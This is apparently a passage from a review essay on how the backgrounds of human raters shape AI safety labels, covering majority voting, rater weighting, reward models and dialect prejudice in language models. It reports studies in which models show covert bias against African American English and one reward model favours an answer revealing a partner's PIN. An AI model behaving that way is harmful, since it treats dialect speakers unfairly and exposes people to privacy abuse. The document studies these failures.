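Insiders with better sensitivity catch 41 of the 50 failures, eight more than the outsiders, and raise only one more false alarm. Insiders with a lower threshold catch five more failures than the outsiders but raise four more false alarms. The outsiders could match this second result if the developer told them to flag more doubtful cases. Insiders could even flag 50% of the dialogues while being worse than outsiders at telling the two kinds apart.

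More elaborate statistics don't solve the problem if they use only the labels. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) estimated raters' tendency to label posts as hate speech with a Rasch model, which gives each rater a single score. Raters were more alert to hate speech against groups they considered competent. But a Rasch model gives the same score to two people who rate the same posts and flag the same number of them, even if one flags only hateful posts and the other only harmless ones.

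Insiders don't always flag more than outsiders. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders gave lower toxicity ratings than insiders to content about Asian people, but higher ones to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) found that raters had only a mild tendency to see more hate in posts about their own group, and some groups didn't have it. *ModelCitizens* describes outsiders as overestimating or missing harm, which treats the insiders' ratings as the ground truth, so the comparison can't test whether insiders are right.

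To decide between the rows of the table, researchers need a ground truth that doesn't come from the raters they are comparing. For advice about a shared phone plan, they could use cases with known outcomes and count the failures each group caught and the false alarms it raised. This is harder for hate speech, where the failure may partly be how members of the targeted group experience the words. Researchers could ask a separate sample of members how the dialogues affected them, then check which raters best predicted their answers.

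The first study by Sap and colleagues comes close to such a test, because the researchers sorted the posts before anyone rated them. A rater with a lower threshold should rate both the anti-Black posts and the posts in African American English as more racist. Instead, raters with stronger racist beliefs gave the anti-Black posts lower ratings and the African American English posts slightly higher ones. A difference in threshold can't explain both results, so if the anti-Black posts count as failures and the African American English posts as harmless, these raters must have been worse at telling the two apart. The evidence is weaker for the African American English posts, where the correlation was only 0.09, and the ground truth was the researchers' own sorting.

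Even without ground truth, researchers could look at which dialogues only the insiders flag. If insiders merely have a lower threshold for flagging, most of these dialogues should be ones that outsiders found borderline. If outsiders were certain that these dialogues were fine, the insiders are probably responding to something outsiders don't see. Researchers would then have to check whether it matters.

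### How little demographics predict

Even a real difference between groups may be very little help in predicting what an individual will do. Suppose someone has to guess whether a STAR rater flagged a hate-speech dialogue. For an out-group rater, the best guess is "no", which is right 59% of the time. For an in-group rater, "yes" and "no" are each right half the time. Knowing the rater's group therefore makes the guesses no more accurate than always guessing "no".

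Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested prediction on a larger scale. They combined five datasets, for a total of 147,297 labels from 2,614 raters, covering offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and the safety ratings from DICES. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict how a particular person would rate a particular text. One version received only the text. Others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, or an identification number that let the model learn that person's rating habits.

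When the model had already seen other ratings by the same people, demographics improved its predictions a little, and each rater's identification number improved them much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the number alone. Demographics hardly helped when the raters were new to the model.

Orlikowski and colleagues found that most of the improvement from adding demographics came from raters whose combination of traits was unique in the data, such as the only Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 with no more than a high school education. For these raters, the description was enough to identify the individual. The model improved little for raters who shared a common profile, so it had learned about individuals rather than groups.

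The raters all lived in the United States, and the study used one fairly small model and, for most tasks, a few hundred raters. A larger study might find patterns that this one missed. Fleisig and colleagues report that in their earlier work, race helped predict hate speech labels, but gender and education didn't.

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) used six labels for each of 6,920 tweets and found no significant difference between women and men in judging whether a tweet was sexist. It did find some differences by ethnicity and region. For instance, raters living in Africa were much less likely to call a tweet sexist.

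The 8% of variation in labels that Mohammadi and colleagues attribute to demographic factors appears to be random error instead. Their model estimates a variance of 33.7 between tweets, 5.5 between individual raters and 0.3 between languages. A model of this type also assumes a fixed variance of 3.3 for random error, which is 8% of the total. Differences between individual raters make up 13%, even after the model accounts for their demographics.

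Groups of raters may differ only on certain texts. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analysed four datasets of harmful language, using up to 19 rater characteristics and more than 300 features of the texts. In two of the datasets, no rater characteristic had a reliable effect by itself, but some mattered in combination with the wording. In one dataset, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. In another, women seemed to give higher ratings to texts with slurs related to prostitution.

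These patterns varied between datasets. When Maurer and colleagues split the raters of one dataset into two demographically similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both. In another dataset, the most consistent predictors were whether a rater was fine with seeing a comment and whether they thought it should be removed. These answers explain little because they nearly restate the rating.

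The same dataset recorded whether raters had themselves been the target of toxic comments, which is closer to lived experience than age or gender. Being a target had no consistent effect alone, but it did when combined with the rater's view of technology's impact on society. Maurer and colleagues were cautious about which effects to count and had to analyse this dataset in small parts, so they could easily have missed weaker effects.

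Studies like these can also miss an experience gap because they average over many ordinary texts. Suppose that, out of a thousand answers, survivors flag ten dangerous ones that everyone else approves, and agree with the other raters on the rest. Their overall flagging rate is only one percentage point higher, so knowing that a rater is a survivor would barely improve a prediction of their labels.

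## Professionals, crowds and people with direct experience

A developer who is unsure whether an answer is harmful can ask a professional such as a psychiatrist, combine the labels of many ordinary raters, or ask people who have been in the user's situation. These groups overlap, since a psychiatrist may also have been a patient, and they sometimes notice the same problems. In the study of chatbots and abuse, for example, survivors and researchers both noticed that warnings about escalation were missing.

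When the groups' ratings differ, the ratings alone rarely show whether one group knows more or just has a different standard for what counts as harmful.

### When a crowd can replace an expert

In 2008 Rion Snow and colleagues tested whether workers on Mechanical Turk could replace language experts. The workers did five tasks, including rating the emotions in a headline and deciding which of two events came first. Their labels agreed well with the experts', and on the emotion task it took about four workers, on average, to match one expert.

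These tasks suited a crowd because any fluent reader can tell that a headline is sad. Workers also make different mistakes, so averaging their labels removes many of the errors. Averaging can't remove a mistake that nearly everyone makes, such as taking an unfamiliar slur for a nickname. And because the experts' labels were the ground truth, the comparison couldn't show where the crowd was right and the experts were wrong.

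In 2016 Zeerak Waseem compared how crowd workers and feminist and anti-racist activists labelled tweets for racism and sexism. The crowd workers called more tweets hate speech than the activists did, though the activists knew more about the subject. Díaz and colleagues note that models trained on the activists' labels performed better. But activists have usually studied racism and sexism, and many have also experienced them, so we can't tell whether study or experience helped. Activists' labels may also be easier for a model to learn because activists share a theory and apply it consistently, whether or not the theory is right.

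Training can lead people to misread a text. The medical experts in Aroyo and Welty's research read into a text relationships they already knew to be true. Suppose a sentence mentions that a patient with malaria received quinine. A doctor asked whether the sentence says that quinine treats malaria may say yes, while a lay reader correctly says no. The doctor would be the better judge of whether quinine does treat malaria. A survivor of abuse could also make the doctor's mistake by reading into an answer a threat she remembers from her own case.

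### Reading tweets from Chicago

Researchers at Columbia University compared training with lived experience more directly, using tweets by young people in Chicago with ties to gangs. They wanted to build software that finds posts expressing aggression or grief, so that outreach workers could calm a dispute before anyone was shot. Grief matters because a young person who mourns a friend online may go on to threaten a rival gang (Chang, Zhong and colleagues, *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context*, 2018).

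*Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019) compared two pairs of raters on 1,851 tweets with images, collected in 2017. The first pair were social work students, one Black and one white, with professional experience in areas such as criminal justice and adolescent development. They learned about the local gangs and their rivalries, spent a week observing 20 of the Twitter users, and practised on 100 tweets while a trainer corrected their mistakes.

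The other pair were a man from the community and a woman who did outreach work, both Black Chicagoans recommended by a local violence-prevention organization. The researchers taught them to use the software but deliberately let them decide for themselves what counted as aggression.

| Share of tweets given each label (%) | Student 1 | Student 2 | Community member 1 | Community member 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
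| Aggression | 2.9 | 4.8 | 13.4 | 20.3 |
| Loss | 15.9 | 15.3 | 18.6 | 11.8 |
| Substance use | 11.7 | 17.2 | 12.6 | 12.3 |

The two students and the two community members largely agreed about loss and substance use but not about aggression. The figures imply that both students saw aggression in about 1% of the tweets, while both community members saw it in about 10%. In 95% of the disagreements between the pairs about aggression, the community members saw it and the students did not.

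A researcher then interviewed each community member about 40 of the tweets. The woman recognized that a handmade card had come from prison, so she labeled the tweet as loss. Both community members thought that people queuing outside a house were waiting to buy drugs, and both recognized a set of drawn faces as local rappers who had been killed. They also knew that "throwing up" a gang's hand sign shows support for the gang, while "throwing down" the sign shows disrespect.

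Most of these facts are checkable, so the community members knew things that the students didn't. But that may not explain all of the disagreement over aggression. Patton and colleagues suggest that the stakes also differed. For the community members, a missed threat could mean the death of someone they knew, while the students may have worried about reinforcing stereotypes of Black youth. Either concern would change how readily a rater flags a tweet, but not how well the rater can distinguish aggressive tweets from others.

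The hand gestures help to separate these explanations. The pairs disagreed about aggression in 42% of the 572 tweets that showed one, compared with 19% of all tweets. The community members were responding to the gestures, but a gesture didn't make the students significantly more likely to see aggression. The students disagreed with each other mostly about handguns, so if someone had told them to flag more doubtful cases, they would probably have added pictures of guns and still missed the gestures.

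The community members weren't more inclined to flag everything, either. When a picture showed a joint and the pairs disagreed about substance use, the students were nearly always the ones who had applied the label. *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (Blandfort, Patton and colleagues, 2018) explains that the project's definition covered any post that discussed or showed drugs. The students may therefore have been following the definition more closely than the community members, who hadn't been taught it. The two groups seem to have used different standards, and knowing the neighbourhood wouldn't make either standard correct.

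The two community members also disagreed with each other, although both knew the neighbourhood. They differed about aggression in 13% of all the tweets and in 29% of those with a hand gesture. They admitted that they had sometimes picked the wrong label by accident, perhaps because they labelled the whole set in about two days.

Nobody checked whether the posts they called aggressive led to violence, so some of their extra flags may have been false alarms. False alarms can do serious harm. Patton and colleagues cite a case in which misread gestures on Facebook led to the arrest of more than 100 young Black men in New York, some of whom had nothing to do with the crime.

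### Teaching the students and settling disputes

Frey, Patton and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, describe how researchers on the same project learned from two young men, one Black and one Latino, who had left gangs. At first, neither man considered his knowledge expertise. They left out important details because they assumed everyone knew them, so the researchers had them go through tweets with people who didn't know their world. A comment box on a rating form might miss the same details because it relies on raters to realise what needs explaining.

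The young men recognized the words of one post as lyrics by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk. An outsider would probably have thought the post was about a real killing and raised a false alarm. In another post, the writer claimed to be smoking "Jay", a rival whom the writer had allegedly killed. Naming marijuana after him was both an insult and a boast, but an outsider would probably have seen only a remark about the drug and missed the aggression. The young men could correct both mistakes, which changing the threshold could not do.

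The young men taught the students that a clapping-hands emoji can stand for shooting and that "lacking" means being caught off guard. A student then used these explanations to interpret a new tweet as a warning not to go out unarmed, because anybody could get shot. Tilton and Dror would expect outsiders who make the effort to generalize in this way, but neither young man had interpreted that tweet, so we don't know whether the student was right.

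The explanations also helped the team build a program that identifies parts of speech in these tweets. It was right 89.8% of the time, compared with 81.5% for a general Twitter tool. Some of the improvement probably came simply from designing the program for this kind of text.

In the project's usual procedure, two students read each tweet. If they disagreed, a local expert or a specialist on the research team compared their interpretations and chose the more accurate one. This works only if at least one student notices the problem. Patton and colleagues' figures imply that at least one community member saw aggression in about 330 tweets where neither student did. Because the students agreed, this procedure alone would never have sent those tweets to an expert. Frey and colleagues had a partial safeguard, because the young men also kept labelling a random sample of posts.

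Chang and colleagues had two people read each of 3,000 tweets and asked young people from the area to help settle disputes. There were few disputes, since the readers' agreement on aggression was very high (Cohen's kappa of 0.94). They may have agreed because they had learned the language well, as the researchers had studied these gangs closely and could ask local youth about slang, or because they missed the same things. To find out which, the researchers would have needed the young people to label the tweets independently, as the community members did for Patton and colleagues.

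Researchers who have independent labels still have to decide how to use them. For the 1,851 tweets with images, Blandfort and colleagues collected labels from both students and both community members, plus another label whenever the students disagreed. At least one person saw aggression in 457 tweets, but a majority saw it in only 185. For loss, the figures were much closer, at 397 and 308.

Local experts' time is scarce, so Patton and colleagues also trained a program to predict where the students and community members would disagree. Using only what the pictures showed, the program reached an F1 score of about 0.55 after 50 tweets, compared with 0.25 for guessing. (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) Researchers could use such predictions to choose which tweets to show the local experts first.

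### Comments about disability

In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025) studied ableist comments, which demean or stereotype disabled people. They collected 200 comments, 175 of them ableist. 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people each rated up to ten comments for toxicity and ableism, using the same definitions and ten-point scales.

Phutane and colleagues emphasise that disabled raters scored the ableist comments much higher than automated toxicity classifiers did, reporting averages of 7.07 and 2.46. However, their results table lists averages between 3.34 and 4.03 for the three classifiers. The scores also measure different things. Perspective, for instance, estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic, while the human raters judged how toxic it was. Perspective could therefore give a high score to a comment that nearly everyone finds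 slightly rude, while a person could give it a low one.

The non-disabled raters provide a better test of an experience gap, because they used the same scale as the disabled raters.

| Average rating out of 10 | Disabled raters | Non-disabled raters |
|---|---|---|
| Ableist comments, toxicity | 7.07 | 6.01 |
| Ableist comments, ableism | 7.15 | 6.19 |
| Other comments, toxicity | 2.55 | 2.44 |
| Other comments, ableism | 2.23 | 2.25 |

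Disabled raters scored the ableist comments about a point higher than the other raters did, but the groups hardly differed on the harmless comments. If disabled people were simply readier to object, they should have scored the harmless comments higher too. This suggests that they were better at telling ableist comments from harmless ones, but the test was fairly easy because some of the harmless comments, such as a complaint that Reddit is toxic, had nothing to do with disability. Even someone with a very low threshold for ableism might have given those comments low scores.

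The non-disabled raters recognized at least some of the ableism, since their average rating of 6.19 for ableism is above the middle of the scale. Much of the gap may therefore reflect disagreement about how bad the comments were. But an average may not show whether one group failed to recognize a few comments as ableist at all.

Phutane and colleagues found many of the comments by searching for posts in which disabled people had called something offensive or ableist, so the ground truth came largely from the same community as the raters who matched it best. This is reasonable if a remark is ableist partly because of how disabled people experience it, but the ratings aren't independent evidence that the community is right.

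The raters' explanations show more clearly what some of them knew. One comment claimed that blind people can't have migraines that make them sensitive to light. A disabled rater replied that many legally blind people have some vision, a fact anyone can check. Other explanations described how a remark feels. For example, raters objected to strangers calling them brave for living with a disability. A non-disabled rater might know that people say this and still think it's a compliment.

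The disabled raters weren't always harsher than everyone else. Google's Gemini model called a prayer for God to take away someone's wheelchair "extremely malicious", but a disabled rater thought people who say such things may not realise that some people need a wheelchair permanently.

Disabled people also disagree with one another. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) asked disabled readers about short stories, including one in which a blind character makes coffee and feels "a sense of accomplishment". A third of the readers labelled that sentence ableist, because it treated an everyday task as an achievement. A developer who asked only one disabled person would probably have heard no objection.

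### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

Professional training doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 answers that GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 gave to invented mental health questions. The psychiatrists practised with the rating instructions together for 90 minutes, then separately scored every answer on eight five-point scales, including empathy, correctness and severity of potential harm.

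Jafari and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers:

reliability = variation between answers / (variation between answers + variation between raters + leftover variation)

A value of 1 would mean that the psychiatrists always gave an answer the same score. The values ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly the chatbot explained its limits) to 0.295 for active listening. Values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor.

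Reliability can be low even when raters rank the answers in the same order, for example if one psychiatrist always gives a point less than another. It can also be low because the answers are all about equally good, which leaves little real difference to detect. Both may have happened here to some extent. The most generous psychiatrist gave an average score of 4.19, the strictest gave 3.64, and many of the answers may have been of similar quality.

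The psychiatrists scored boundaries by different standards. The strictest gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, and explained that a high score required the chatbot to remind users that it was an AI and not a professional. The most generous was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to provide therapy. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low. But the strictest psychiatrist gave nearly every answer a 2 because few met the requirement for a high score, which is different from ranking the answers in the opposite order to the others.

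Jafari and colleagues call this an irreducible conflict of values. The disagreement about what chatbots should do might be irreducible, but clearer instructions could still settle how to score the answers. If the form had asked whether the chatbot said it was an AI, the psychiatrists would probably have agreed, and the developer could then have decided whether to require that disclosure.

Other differences would be harder to fix with a clearer form. In interviews, one psychiatrist put avoiding direct harm first. Another worried more that a safe but cold answer would make a person close the chat and not look for help again. The third stressed that advice suited to one culture could be wrong for another, and that a chatbot can't know how isolated a user is or whom they could turn to. Each was concerned about a real danger, and an average of their scores wouldn't represent any of their views.

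Jafari and colleagues say that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, but in their table, disagreement was slightly higher for answers that might reinforce hallucinations. Ratings of those answers differed from the group's mean by an average of 0.602 points, compared with 0.598 for answers that might support suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), the lowest. The gap between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant but only 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

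The harm scores are hard to interpret because Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every scale, but later treat high harm scores as signs of more harm. The strictest psychiatrist gave the highest harm scores, averaging over 4.7, and so thought the answers either almost harmless or very dangerous, depending on which description is right.

The study doesn't show which psychiatrist would best predict what happens to users, and there is reason to doubt that any of them would predict it well. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' judgments of suicide risk were only slightly better than chance. Those clinicians were judging patients, whereas the three psychiatrists had only a short text. People who have been suicidal might know better which answers would have kept them talking, but none rated these answers for comparison.

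This disagreement makes it harder to use professionals as the experts in a sandwiching experiment, where their judgments serve as the target for less capable overseers. The study included only three psychiatrists, too few to show how common each view is in the profession. But a developer who had hired just one of them would have seen no disagreement, and might have mistaken that person's standard for the profession's.

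### Who reports bias in medical answers

In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) asked physicians, members of the public and specialists in health equity (the absence of unfair, avoidable differences in health between groups) to look for bias in answers from Med-PaLM 2, an older Google medical model. Some questions were ordinary medical queries and others were meant to provoke biased answers. All three groups rated the answers to 238 of the questions, usually with three raters from each group per answer.

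| | Physicians | Equity specialists | Consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual ratings that reported bias | 8% | 22% | 43% |
| Answers that a majority called biased | 4 | 19 | 50 |
| Agreement on whether bias was present (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Consumers agreed hardly more than they would have by chance about which answers were biased (alpha = 0.02). If a particular answer had contained something that most of them recognized from their own lives, their flags should have clustered on it. Consumers clearly had a lower threshold for reporting bias than the professionals, but it isn't clear that they noticed biases the professionals had missed. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that consumers may have reported bias as a precaution when they lacked the expertise to judge.

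The consumers also varied, and each person's experience might have helped with only a few answers. Age made the largest difference. People aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings, compared with 22% for those aged 65 or over. Black consumers reported it in 59% of their ratings and white consumers in 37%. Younger people may know more about some kinds of bias, or they may use the word more broadly. The percentages fit either explanation because there was no ground truth to compare the ratings with.

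The instructions also left room for different standards. An answer could count as biased for leaving out social causes of illness, such as poor access to care. A physician who thinks first of biology may not notice the omission, while an equity specialist may expect every answer to mention social causes. But the two groups reported bias at similar rates on the study's own larger collection of questions designed to expose it, physicians in 14% of their ratings and equity specialists in 13%.

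A few answers can be checked against medical evidence, without relying on the raters. Pfohl and colleagues asked Med-PaLM 2 nine questions from earlier research on racial myths in medicine, and five physicians and five equity specialists rated each answer. One answer repeated a false belief about differences in skin thickness between Black and white people. An older version of the model had correctly said that skin colour doesn't affect thickness, yet two of the equity specialists judged the newer answer less biased, and only one judged it more biased.

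Only one physician and one equity specialist flagged the false claim, so a majority vote in either group would have overruled them.

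## Combining judgments when only a few raters know

When most raters lack the relevant experience, a majority vote usually loses what the others know, and hiring more raters can make this worse.

### How a majority outvotes the raters who know

Suppose a chatbot recommends a separate phone plan and leaves out the warning about an abusive partner. One in five raters has the experience to see the danger and flags the answer 90% of the time. The others flag it 10% of the time, more or less by accident. The chance that a randomly chosen rater flags it is

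0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

A majority of five randomly chosen raters flags the answer about 11% of the time, and a majority of 25 does so about 0.5% of the time. A developer who paid for one label per answer would therefore catch more than twice as many of these failures as one who paid for five and took the majority. If exactly one of the five raters were informed, the rate would fall from 11% to about 5%, because a random panel sometimes includes two or three informed raters.

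The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 when a majority judges better than its individual members. His jury theorem assumes that voters judge independently and that each has the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter's chance is below one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

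| Chance that each rater is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 26% | 11% | 0.5% |

A developer who looks only at overall accuracy may miss the reversal and conclude that adding raters helped, because the reversal affects only some answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers contain the hidden danger, and raters judge each of the other 950 correctly 90% of the time. A single rater gets 87% of the answers right and catches 13 of the 50 dangerous ones. A majority vote of five raters gets 95% right but catches only about six. A majority vote of 25 also gets 95% right and usually catches none.

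In real data, majority labels often differ from individual raters' labels. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, compared each rater's labels with the majority's. Of the 82 people who labelled emotions in online comments, 27 agreed poorly with the majority about disgust (Cohen's kappa below 0.3). In a separate set of sentiment labels, the average kappa with the majority was 0.37 for Black raters and 0.42 for white raters. That gap is small compared with the differences among raters of the same race, and carelessness can also lower agreement. The comparison shows whose labels the majority vote discards, but not whether those labels were right.

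The developer could instead act on any single flag. In the phone-plan example, at least one of five raters would flag the dangerous answer 78% of the time. But if each rater also flags 10% of harmless answers, at least one of the five would flag 41% of those. Someone would then have to read the raters' reasons and decide, as the third reader did in STAR when two ratings were far apart.

### How reliability scores can punish the informed rater

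Some developers give more weight to reliable raters instead of counting every vote equally. The best-known method, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, doesn't need an answer key:

1. Guess the correct labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's labels with these guesses to estimate how often the rater misses failures and raises false alarms.
3. Guess the labels again, giving more weight to raters who seem to make fewer errors.
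4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guesses stop changing.

This works well when most raters are competent and a few click at random, but it can fail badly when most raters share a blind spot. In the earlier panel, all four raters flag twenty insults among 100 answers, but only the fourth also flags ten dangerous answers. The first step labels those ten answers harmless. The second step then scores the other three raters as perfect and counts ten false alarms against the fourth on 80 supposedly harmless answers, a rate of 12.5%.

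In the third step, the fourth rater's flag multiplies the odds of a failure by 8, because this rater seems to flag every failure and one in eight harmless answers. But the other three raters didn't flag the answer, and even if the method allows each of them a 1% chance of missing a failure, their votes together divide the odds by a million. The method still labels the ten answers harmless, and the only rater who saw the danger gets the worst score.

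Dawid and Skene's method is more likely to find an informed minority when several of its members rate the same answers, because they then flag the same ones more often than chance would explain. A panel of three to five raters will rarely include enough informed members. The developer can also add answers whose consequences it already knows and use them to estimate the raters' error rates.

Simpler quality checks have the same weakness. Suppose a developer drops raters who agree with the majority on less than 75% of answers. The test set has 100 answers about abusive relationships, 40 of which contain a danger that the majority never flags. An informed rater who flags 36 of those 40 can agree with the majority on at most 64 answers, so the developer drops that rater. Fleisig and colleagues cite research by Kapania and colleagues in which people who build AI systems couldn't tell minority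 opinions from noise.

### What the reward model learns

If the developer uses the labels to train a chatbot, the missed danger affects later answers too. Suppose raters compare many pairs of answers about phone plans, and in each pair one answer includes the warning and the other is shorter. The 26% who see a danger prefer the warning, and the rest prefer the short answer.

If the developer keeps every rater's choice, the reward model learns to predict that 26% of raters will prefer the answer with the warning. Under the preference formula, it scores that answer about one point lower than the other, since ln(0.26/0.74) is −1.05. If the developer instead keeps only the majority choice of five raters for each comparison, the gap grows to about two points. With panels of 25, it exceeds five points, so the reward model favors the wrong answer much more strongly than if every choice had been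 kept.

Keeping every label reduces that confidence but doesn't change which answer scores higher. Reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to give the higher-scoring answer, not to reproduce the split between raters, so the chatbot may leave out the warning nearly every time even though a quarter of the raters wanted it.

Reward models can also fail for users whose language differs from most of the training examples. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on prompts and answers in standard American English, then on versions that a program had rewritten in African American English. All 17 chose the better answer less often in the rewritten versions, by about four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. When a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model preferred a refusal in the standard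 English version but an answer that supplied "1234" in the rewritten version.

All 17 models gave the program's rewritten answers lower scores than the originals. The rewriting itself may explain some of the drop, since readers had found the program's respellings only moderately natural. When Mire and colleagues used pairs of texts written by people, 11 of the 17 models gave the African American English version a higher average score. The researchers also point out that little is known about who rates the data behind most reward models, so their results can't show whether raters disliked the dialect, rarely saw it, or had nothing to do with the errors.

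### What human feedback did to dialect prejudice

Human feedback can correct one form of a prejudice and leave another in place, as Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave language models pairs of tweets with the same meaning. One tweet might begin "I be so happy when I wake up" and the other "I am so happy when I wake up". They measured how strongly each model associated adjectives such as "lazy" or "intelligent" with the writer. The prompts never mentioned race, so any difference revealed what they call covert prejudice. To measure overt prejudice, they asked the models directly about African Americans.

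They compared GPT-3, which was trained without human feedback, and its successor GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. The scores below show how favourable the models' strongest associations were, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| When asked about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| When judging the writer of a tweet in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

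The improvement in the first row is statistically significant, but the change in the second is not. The gap between overt and covert prejudice widened mainly because the overt associations improved. Hofmann and colleagues write that human feedback exacerbates this gap, but GPT-3.5 also differed from GPT-3 in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of feedback.

The prejudice also affected decisions in hypothetical cases. In one test, the only evidence in a criminal trial was a text by the defendant. Across the models tested, the conviction rate was 68.7% when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English.

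Hofmann and colleagues didn't study raters, so their findings don't show that raters lacked the experience to recognize dialect prejudice. The researchers note that common datasets for human feedback don't include examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. A Black rater who has often faced this prejudice can't flag it in answers they never see. Even with the right examples, a rater may be unable to detect it from one answer, because it appears only when someone compares how the model treats many matched texts. The raters may therefore have missed the prejudice because they saw too little of the model's behavior, a problem called partial observability.

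Earlier stages of training also seem partly responsible. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that models absorb the prejudice from web text, including parodies of Black speech. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes research finding that training-data filters disproportionately removed African American English, which made up as little as 0.007% of documents in some major datasets.

Later models still show the prejudice. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models released in 2024 score 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits. When the models scored one tweet at a time, they rated the African American English versions as less articulate by 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations, a moderate difference. The gaps generally grew when a model scored both tweets together, by about 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3.

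Naming the dialect often made the scores even more biased. This result and the earlier finding about overt prejudice can both be right, though Kondapally and colleagues present them as contradictory. They named the dialect of a tweet, whereas Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as a group.

In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) found a weaker effect in ten open-weight models that judged people as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. On average, negative adjectives were about 17% more likely after a sentence in African American English than after the same sentence in standard English. This difference was only modestly larger than the change in the models' scores from trivial details, such as whether a person liked red or blue.

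Developers can train a model against the prejudice once someone has assembled matched examples. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. This reduced the gap in scores for about half the traits when the model scored tweets one at a time, but the results were inconsistent when it compared them directly.

### Choosing whose votes count

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) let a developer choose whose judgments a system follows. They started with 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of about 17,000. They trained a model on these ratings and the raters' answers about themselves to predict how each rater would score a new comment. The developer then specifies a jury's makeup, such as six women and six men. The system draws 100 such juries from the pool, averages the predicted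 scores within each jury, and uses the median of those averages.

The model's predictions for individual raters were off by an average of 0.61 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.90 for a standard system that makes one prediction for everybody. The improvement was largest for Black raters, whose average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. Using only a rater's demographic groups reduced the overall error to 0.81, so most of the gain came from the person's own earlier ratings.

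Sixteen moderators of online communities designed juries with 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original data implied. These juries changed about 14% of the system's decisions, mostly on comments that the original raters had disagreed about more than usual. Gordon and colleagues did not test whether the new decisions were more accurate, and some comments may have no single right answer.

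Adding a few informed jurors may not be enough to change a majority vote. Gordon and colleagues imagine a community that gives four of 12 jury seats to members of the group a news story is about. Suppose each juror votes yes or no, and informed jurors flag a hidden danger 90% of the time while the others flag it 10% of the time. With four informed jurors, a majority flags the danger only about 3% of the time. This rises to 29% with six informed jurors and 87% with eight.

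The result also depends on how the system combines scores. For toxicity, it averages them and labels a comment toxic if the average is at least 1. Four jurors who give a comment a 3 can therefore outweigh eight who give it a 0. This helps when the four have recognized a real danger, but four mistaken jurors can outweigh the other eight in the same way.

Jury learning also requires the dataset to record whatever makes a juror informed. Many datasets record gender, but few record whether a rater has lived with a controlling partner. The pool has to include enough people with that experience, and their past ratings must help predict how they would judge the new problem. A survivor's ratings of insults may not predict well how she would judge advice about phone plans. Whoever picks the jury also has to know which experience is relevant, as when choosing the experts for sandwiching.

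*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) automates that last choice for offensive text. One model predicts which group a text targets, and another predicts how raters from that group would score it. If the group's predicted rating differs from the majority's, the system can send the text to a person for review. This approach reduced the error in predicting the targeted group's average rating by 22%, from 0.76 to 0.59 points, compared with a model that ignores who the raters are.

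In a sample of 100 texts, the system named exactly the right groups for 58 and at least some of them for 81. It most often missed groups targeted because of their race. It would help little with the phone plan, because that advice endangers some users without targeting any group. It also learns what members of a group tend to say, so it could repeat a mistake that most of them make and miss a danger that only a few have noticed. Fleisig and colleagues warn that such predictions can't replace recruiting people from the groups concerned.

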